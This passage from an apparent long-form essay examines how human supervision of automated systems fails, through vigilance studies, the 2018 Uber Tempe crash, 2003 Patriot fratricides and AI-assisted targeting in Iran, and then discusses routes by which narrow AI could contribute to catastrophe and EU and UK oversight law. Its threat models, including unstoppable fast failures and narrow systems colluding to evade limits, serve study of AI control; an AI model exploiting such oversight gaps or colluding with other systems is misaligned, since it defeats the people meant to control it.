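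Bainbridge, citing earlier research on vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer is used because it can process more information faster than a person, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

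Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Making a machine more reliable is still worthwhile, but it reduces harm by less than expected if the supervisor then catches a smaller share of the failures. In a hypothetical example, a machine fails 100 times a year and its well-practised supervisor catches 90 of the failures, leaving 10. A better machine fails only 10 times a year, but its bored supervisor catches 2, leaving 8. The tenfold improvement in reliability has reduced uncaught failures by only a fifth. An owner who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 90 per cent would have expected one uncaught failure a year.

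### Experiments on watching and taking over

The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later one. Performance clearly declined, but "impossible" seems too strong when people still caught nearly three signals in four. But Mackworth's signals came every few minutes on average, while the supervisor of a good machine may wait months for one.

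In two experiments reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked at a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose software had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its misses, while those whose software alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent. When watching the gauges was the only task, people did well in both conditions. Divided attention therefore seems to matter as much as boredom, and a supervisor who has other tasks is a poor safeguard.

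Driving studies usually measure how long a person takes to resume control after a request. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed and let them take over when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from under 2 seconds to nearly 26. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, mostly of more urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

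A designer who planned around the average would leave many drivers too little time. These figures also measure only the time until a driver starts to act. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the software, 1,443 in total. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, but the study was observational, and other changes at the centres may explain part of it.

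Time and training don't guarantee that a supervisor will catch errors either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on AI and had 75 minutes to work through the cases. Those given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3 per cent. The trial used a general-purpose model, but a doctor checking a narrow diagnostic program faces much the same task.

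### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
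|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
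| 0.02 | – | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 miles an hour | – |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

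She was streaming a television programme. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But she would have had to spot the danger unaided, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, far less time than anyone in the takeover experiments needed.

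Little on the route had prompted the operator to look up. She had completed it 73 times with the car driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It concludes that people are very bad at monitoring such systems.

Uber had also removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber gave that work to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. It rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras pointed at its operators, even though checks over ten months had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements,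 its braking system prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Volvo's automatic brake would probably have been a better safeguard than the operator, because it doesn't get worse from lack of practice or lose attention on a monotonous road. An attentive operator might also have saved the pedestrian, and could have handled many situations that Volvo's engineers never considered.

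### The Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

The US Army's Patriot system finds aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The software followed hand-written rules, so it is a doubtful example of AI, but its crews had the same job as anyone supervising a fast and usually reliable machine.

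The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria were too broad because programmers had written them to cover such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the jet's crew did not know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

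The crew had about one minute to decide. They had the authority to intervene and a working switch, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little reason to doubt what the screen showed. They fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had acted "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

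Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would take a second look before anything fired. This safeguard failed in early April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the 1970s, describes what happened. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would cause a launch.

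The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up about 18 per cent of the targets they engaged but only about one in 20,000 allied flights. A crew that learned to trust the system because it nearly always ignored friendly aircraft would have trusted it far too much when it proposed to fire.

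The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second incident and forbidden the batteries to fire without its specific permission. Hawley points out that in practice this took them out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before permission could. The ban did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He thinks a largely automatic mode is necessary when many missiles arrive at once, and he blames the Army for using it without preparing its crews. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had cut both their training and their level of experience after the 1991 Gulf War.

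### Maven in Iran, 2026

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, gathers intelligence and proposes targets but does not fire weapons. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

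The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so each check could have taken much longer. If 50 teams shared the targets, each team had over an hour per target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. The pace is a reason to ask how carefully people checked, but the answer depends on how many reviewers there were and what they could see.

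The dispute centres on a strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day. O'Connor puts the number of children killed at about 120. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

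Officials who spoke to the press blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In late November the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

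Bloomberg's account and Petraeus's are compatible, because a person can approve a recommendation with no independent way of knowing that the building is now a school. If that happened at Minab, the person who approved the strike had formal authority over it but lacked the understanding needed to use that authority well. This is only one plausible reading until the inquiry's findings are published.

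Central Command has since tightened its procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence. Software may well be better than a tired analyst at spotting an out-of-date record, but using it as a check again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the check fails.

### Who is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they knew enough about its behaviour and could control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act on rules that no programmer wrote and no operator could foresee. Neither had enough control, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias thought that society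 must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its existing ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little real control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Unlike Matthias, who worries that nobody will be blamed, Elish observes that somebody usually is, and often the wrong person.

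Both cases from official inquiries give Elish some support. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and a product of hindsight. In a 2004 newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said of the Patriot crews that he did "not hold these young men responsible".

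The Tempe operator is easier to blame than the Patriot officer, because she broke a rule she knew and probably could have prevented the death. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Uber was also at fault, because it had good reason to expect that some operators would stop watching.

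The main reply to Matthias is that the people who design and deploy a machine remain answerable for it. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the practices people adopt, not on how complex the machine is. Someone who releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict it has chosen to take that risk, like the owner of a dangerous dog. *Machine Failing* (2024) reasons similarly about military accidents, including the Patriot shoot-downs. It finds that software choices by procurement officials and contractors were central, without denying that operators also made errors.

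This reply works well for the Tempe crash and the Patriot missile system. Uber's engineers could have allowed for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block, and the Army had years of warnings about automatic mode. The reply works less well for a ranking system that retrains itself every few minutes. The system's owner can fairly be held liable for the damage, as companies are for many accidents they could not foresee, but that only determines who pays. Matthias was asking who deserves blame, and sometimes nobody may deserve it, or many people may each deserve a little.

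### What supervision does achieve

Supervision works much better when the machine warns the supervisor. The operator in the Tempe crash monitored the road poorly. But about 19 minutes before the crash, the same car alerted her that its system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

People also help when failures develop slowly or take a form nobody planned for. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's staff could decide to park the whole fleet. Pilots on shore can redirect an ocean glider days before it drifts into trouble. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect, even though most of their own remedies depend on it. The Patriot crew followed its procedures, but a less obedient crew might have hesitated long enough for the Tornado's label to change.

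One person can supervise several machines only if there is time to spare, and staffing for the average workload leaves too few supervisors when they are needed most. Suppose each robot requests help every 40 minutes on average and each request takes two minutes. Ten robots keep a supervisor busy half the time. If a power cut makes requests four times as frequent, they need two supervisors working without a break, and with only one the queue grows until the power returns.

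An owner can arrange some of the other conditions. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency brake switched on. Hawley asks for testing with real operators early enough to change the design, and for crews who learn from hard cases when to distrust the system. Hawley warns that without adequate training, a crew adds so little that the system is in effect fully automatic. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, proposes certifying weapons before the military buys them, so that commanders know in which conditions the weapons are likely to fail.

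No form of human supervision helps when harm occurs faster than a person can respond. Bainbridge advised leaving a failure to a human operator if the process can safely wait several minutes, and using a reliable automatic response if the failure develops within seconds. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

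## Whether narrow systems could cause a catastrophe

The failures of taxis, trading programs and missile batteries killed people or cost a great deal of money, but none threatened humanity as a whole. In 2021 McLean and colleagues wrote that narrow systems can create safety risks but "do not, at present, pose a significant threat to humanity". They made this claim in the introduction to their review of the risks of general AI and did not test it in the review.

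The reviewers searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 articles. They removed duplicates and articles that did not meet their criteria, then added five from other articles' bibliographies, for a total of 16. Half of these were philosophical discussions. The criteria excluded articles that dealt only with narrow AI, so the review could not include evidence that such systems are dangerous or that they are harmless.

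Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, compares specialised AI software to the gears and springs of a machine in an opinion piece for the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (Spanish edition: *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). He argues that a broken gear may ruin the product that contains it but does not turn into a killer robot, and that a program that reads number plates won't either. He is arguing against the idea that AI could make itself superintelligent and escape control. His comparison is reassuring about number-plate readers, but much less so about a missile-warning system, where one faulty part could ruin a product people's lives depend on.

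Bentley had made a stronger claim at a European Parliament workshop in October 2017. According to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), he argued that AI is good at specific tasks but will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity significantly.

### The argument and its weak premise

Neither Bentley nor McLean and colleagues set out a formal argument, but their reasoning seems to be roughly this:

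1. A system can cause a catastrophe only if it can defeat people's efforts to stop it.
2. Narrow systems cannot defeat those efforts.
3. Narrow systems therefore cannot cause a catastrophe.

The first premise has some appeal because harm on a global scale usually takes time, and people normally switch off a machine that is doing obvious damage. Some formal risk models also start from a system that nobody can resist. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, the model of a sudden loss of control begins with a superintelligent AI that makes biological weapons and builds drones, and it ends with human extinction.

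But "defeat" can mean either outwitting people or outpacing them. Robert Morris's worm and Knight Capital's router both did their damage before anyone could stop them. If outpacing people counts as defeating them, the second premise is false. If only outwitting them counts, the second premise is plausible, but the first is hard to defend, because a system could cause a disaster within minutes without outwitting anyone. Most critics dispute the first premise.

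Whether narrow systems could cause a catastrophe also depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation. *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) uses the lower threshold of crippling damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would probably meet the second definition but might not meet the first.

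There are at least four ways in which a narrow system might contribute to a catastrophe without being able to outwit anyone.

| Route | Why a narrow system could be enough | Closest event so far |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over nuclear weapons | It needs only permission to act and a false alarm | False alarms that people recognised in time |
| Smaller harms that add up | No single system has to do much damage | Individual harms, but no collapse |
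| Chain reactions among systems | Together they act faster than people can respond | The 2010 flash crash, which involved no weapons |
| Misuse | People supply the planning and the intent | Destructive computer viruses that did not depend on AI |

Nobody can say precisely how likely such catastrophes are. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis methods, lists transport disruption, energy system failure, new pathogens and military escalation as possible AI catastrophes, and describes the distribution of losses from each as unknown.

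### Authority over nuclear weapons

An unintelligent machine can do enormous damage if people have connected it to a weapon. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, shares much of Bentley's scepticism about superintelligence. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he says he thinks the real danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these normally threaten individuals but not humanity. He makes an exception for a dumb machine with "the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction".

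Bundy's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and lasers would destroy the missiles on their way up. All this had to happen within seconds, so no person could check the warning first. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm, which would start the war the shield was supposed to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but in those cases a person was able to call off any retaliation.

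Turchin and Denkenberger also note that computer errors were one of the main causes of past nuclear near misses. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. They imagine a future planning system that picks a dangerous way to "win" a nuclear war, such as blackmail or a pre-emptive strike.

A hypothetical example shows how much the risk can depend on human review. Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once every ten years on average, and the officers on duty recognise 99 out of 100 as false. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 5 per cent (1 − e^(−0.05)). If the same system, no more intelligent, could launch by itself, the chance would be over 99 per cent (1 − e^(−5)).

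The figure of 99 in 100 may be too high. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had little time to question what their screen showed, and they trusted it. Officers facing a nuclear alert would also have only minutes. Keeping a person in the chain of command reduces the risk a great deal if that person has independent information, and perhaps very little otherwise.

A narrow system could also make nuclear war more likely without any authority to launch weapons. Boyd and Wilson report that Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, is concerned about software that analyses satellite images and ocean sensor data. Missile submarines deter a first strike because they can hide, survive it and retaliate. A program that reliably located them would weaken that deterrent, even if it did nothing else.

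People who dismiss the danger from superintelligence often take the danger from narrow systems seriously. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. But they accept that AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could accidentally kill millions, and they think a flawed, less intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. They expect everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

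A narrow system's error could start a nuclear war, which is the conclusion that matters. A defender of the original argument might reply that the real cause would be the people who gave the machine its authority. Those people would certainly deserve much of the blame, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that the error could start the war. The false alarms are precedents for such an error, although in each of them a person still had to decide whether to launch weapons.

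### Smaller harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that an AI catastrophe could build up gradually. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period, until some shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

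The hypothesis is that local harms build on one another, AI connects some important systems but not all of them, and changes in one area feed back into others. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2035. Fake videos and mass surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into larger networks, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

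Harms accumulate when they occur faster than society can repair them. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, each disruption removes 2 points, and its institutions can restore up to 5 points a year. Two disruptions a year do no lasting damage, but three remove 6 points, so resilience falls by 1 point a year and reaches 60 after 40 years. A shock of 70 points, which the society could have survived at the start, would then destroy it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs testing with computer simulations.

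She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

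Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the model's complexity is a strength because the world is complex. She is right about the world, but a hypothesis that fits almost any sequence of bad events is hard to test. She sees no inherent reason to think this hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, though there is also no clear reason to think them equally likely.

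Her scenario is also only partly about narrow AI. Advanced AI systems run much of the infrastructure in it, and some of the malicious software has become agentic. But trading programs and surveillance systems that each perform a single task could still do much of the damage. Kasirzadeh adds in a footnote that even the decisive hypothesis does not strictly require general AI, because a narrow system with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable abilities would also fit it.

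*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, also divides large-scale social risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI as accumulative. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a related idea called gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to need people less and therefore stop serving them. Gradual disempowerment depends on AI outperforming people in many roles, so it fits general AI better than a collection of narrow systems.

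### Chain reactions among weapons

Turchin and Denkenberger's list of catastrophes includes a wrong command to an army of robots. Boyd and Wilson reply that a catastrophe wouldn't require a wrong command. They worry more about weapons that get out of control, and imagine an equivalent of the 2010 flash crash involving a huge swarm of armed drones.

They do not set out a mechanism, but a simple model gives one. Suppose two armies face each other with weapons that fire automatically when they detect an attack, and each engagement provokes k further engagements on average. If k is less than 1, a single false detection leads on average to this many engagements in total:

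N = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the chain may continue until the weapons run out or somebody stops it. Neither army could work out k beforehand, because it depends on the enemy's secret rules as well as its own. Each army might test its weapons thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

A chain reaction among armed drones would be harder to stop than one in the stock market, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas no neutral party can pause two armies at once. Share prices also recovered within the hour, but deaths would be permanent. But drones have limited battery charge and explosives, while a trading program can send orders all day. A chain reaction among a few hundred drones would be a terrible battle, but it would not be a global catastrophe unless it led commanders to use larger weapons.

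Turchin and Denkenberger similarly think small armed drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe alone, though they do not rule out an accidental war between large swarms. So the precedent for this route comes from finance, and the military version is still hypothetical. The most plausible way for it to cause a global disaster is probably through nuclear weapons.

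### Misuse

When people use a narrow system as a weapon, they supply whatever general intelligence the plan requires, so the system needs to be good at only one part of the plan. The contest is between one group of people and another.

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose decisions or mistakes cause them. Under narrow AI, their examples of deliberate harm include dangerous biotechnology and swarms of killer drones. They give most attention to computer viruses with some AI in them. Such a virus could adapt to many kinds of hardware and write emails that trick people into installing it. It would become a global risk if the machines it infected were spread across the world, or if even a few of them could act globally, as nuclear control systems can.

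Turchin and Denkenberger cite as precedents Stuxnet, which they regard as a state's weapon of cyberwar, and the WannaCry and Petya ransomware epidemics of 2017. These attacks were serious, but none came close to ending civilisation or depended on AI. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a virus affecting only one area, such as cars or factories, would not cause extinction. They think a catastrophe would require a designer who wanted to do as much damage as possible, and either many viruses at once or a single one that could infect almost every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, security companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable machines, but a surprise attack would leave no time to do so.

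Narrow AI has also become a less distinct category. An attacker who wanted a virus to send convincing emails today would probably use a general-purpose language model, so the most worrying virus might not be narrow.

Biology is a clearer example of how narrow tools could contribute to a catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson worry that systems building on AlphaFold could make an engineered pandemic more likely, by accident or on purpose. They cite a 2008 survey that put the chance of human extinction from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 2 per cent. The survey predates AlphaFold and covers engineered pandemics of every origin, so it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. A program that predicts protein shapes also doesn't make or spread pathogens, so an attacker would still have to do both.

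### The case for ordinary safeguards

If narrow systems are dangerous mainly because of what people connect them to, limiting those connections should make them safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest similar limits in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, although their main concern is general AI. They would train an agent on limited data for one task and restrict its actions to that task's domain, such as driving a car or operating laboratory equipment. A separate AI with no goals of its own could check each proposed action for possible harm. They conclude that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if these limits make the risk of losing control small enough.

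Their main reservation is collusion, in which several narrow systems together achieve what none could alone. In a mild version, rival shops' pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Limits on each program would not prevent this, because every price would be within the rules.

Restricting a system's actions also helps only if the permitted actions are harmless. An automatic launch system might have just one permitted action and still be extremely dangerous, despite being extremely narrow. Bengio and colleagues are mostly concerned with agents that pursue goals their owners did not intend, so their proposal offers less protection against a system that does what its owner allowed at the wrong moment.

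The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control without drastic measures. They do not recommend that a person approve every decision, because the person tends to become a rubber stamp. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering:

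- Fail-safes put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- "Least privilege" gives it access only to what its task requires.
- Reversible actions let people undo its mistakes.

Several of these would have helped in earlier cases. A circuit breaker could have stopped Knight's router within seconds, and regulators introduced new ones for the stock market after the flash crash. Their response is also evidence against the accumulative hypothesis, because they repaired a weakness before the next shock. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against misuse at the point of attack, for example with email filters, and note that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

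Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies have good reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed. But they acknowledge that social media turned out differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell which company's product failed, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms come from ranking algorithms. Competition therefore did little to make those algorithms safer, and regulators were slow to act. Kasirzadeh expects slow harms like these, with no obvious culprit, to accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such harms are extremely serious, but doubt that they would end civilisation.

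They hold that the danger of a system depends on its power to change the world, not on its intelligence, which puts them closer on this point to the critics of the original argument than to Bentley. They want to prevent even very capable systems from acquiring too much power. They concede that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they propose to avoid concentrating so much control in one company.

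Their analysis explicitly excludes military AI, which involves classified systems and, in their view, pressures that need separate study. Their optimism therefore does not extend to nuclear command or automatic weapons, where a narrow system could do the most damage in the least time.

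## Laws and proposals on operation without human control

European AI law, the rules for driverless vehicles and the rules for weapons each define autonomy differently. None of the definitions sets a minimum length of time, so a machine that runs alone for a minute can count as autonomous. Any rules that address duration treat it as a condition of use.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 3(1), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Software that acts only in virtual environments, such as a share-trading program, can therefore qualify.

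*Recital 12*, an explanatory note to the Act from the European Commission, describes "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence" from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. This is a very low bar, since even a grammar checker has some independence when it finds mistakes that nobody pointed out.

The requirement to infer excludes much more. The recital leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people, which probably excludes Knight Capital's order router and an ordinary implanted defibrillator. Both can run unattended, so a machine can meet the 2008 definition of autonomy and still fall outside the Act, even though the Act covers a chatbot that stops after every answer.

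#### What Article 14 requires

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

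The people assigned to this work must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override the system and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

This list covers most of what a supervisor needs to restore control, but it omits time. A system could have a well-trained supervisor and a working stop button and still do all its damage in half a second, before the supervisor can react. A court might decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system, but the article doesn't include an explicit time requirement. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since doctors who had taken a course on AI still did worse when a language model gave them bad advice.

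A high-risk system that complies with Article 14 cannot be autonomous on the strict reading of external control, because someone must be able to stop it. It can be autonomous on the loose reading, because the article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a person great harm.

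Article 14 sets no maximum running time, but people must be able to oversee the system for as long as it is in use. How often they have to check it depends on the risks.

#### Exclusions and delays

Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the robots Bekey was writing about. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves road vehicles and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved machinery into this second group in 2026 because the AI Act and the machinery regulation might overlap. Legislators can still write duties similar to Article 14's into these other laws.

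Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

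One reason for the delay is that companies lack the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

### Driverless vehicles

#### Britain

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines autonomous travel much more exactly. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The equipment can include software and electronics outside the vehicle.

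This definition falls between the strict and loose readings. A car does not count as autonomous while an attentive person is ready to brake, even if it would carry on without that person. It can still count as autonomous if a remote adviser answers occasional questions or if the company can park its whole fleet. If Waymo's remote staff work as the company describes, its cars would travel autonomously in the British sense.

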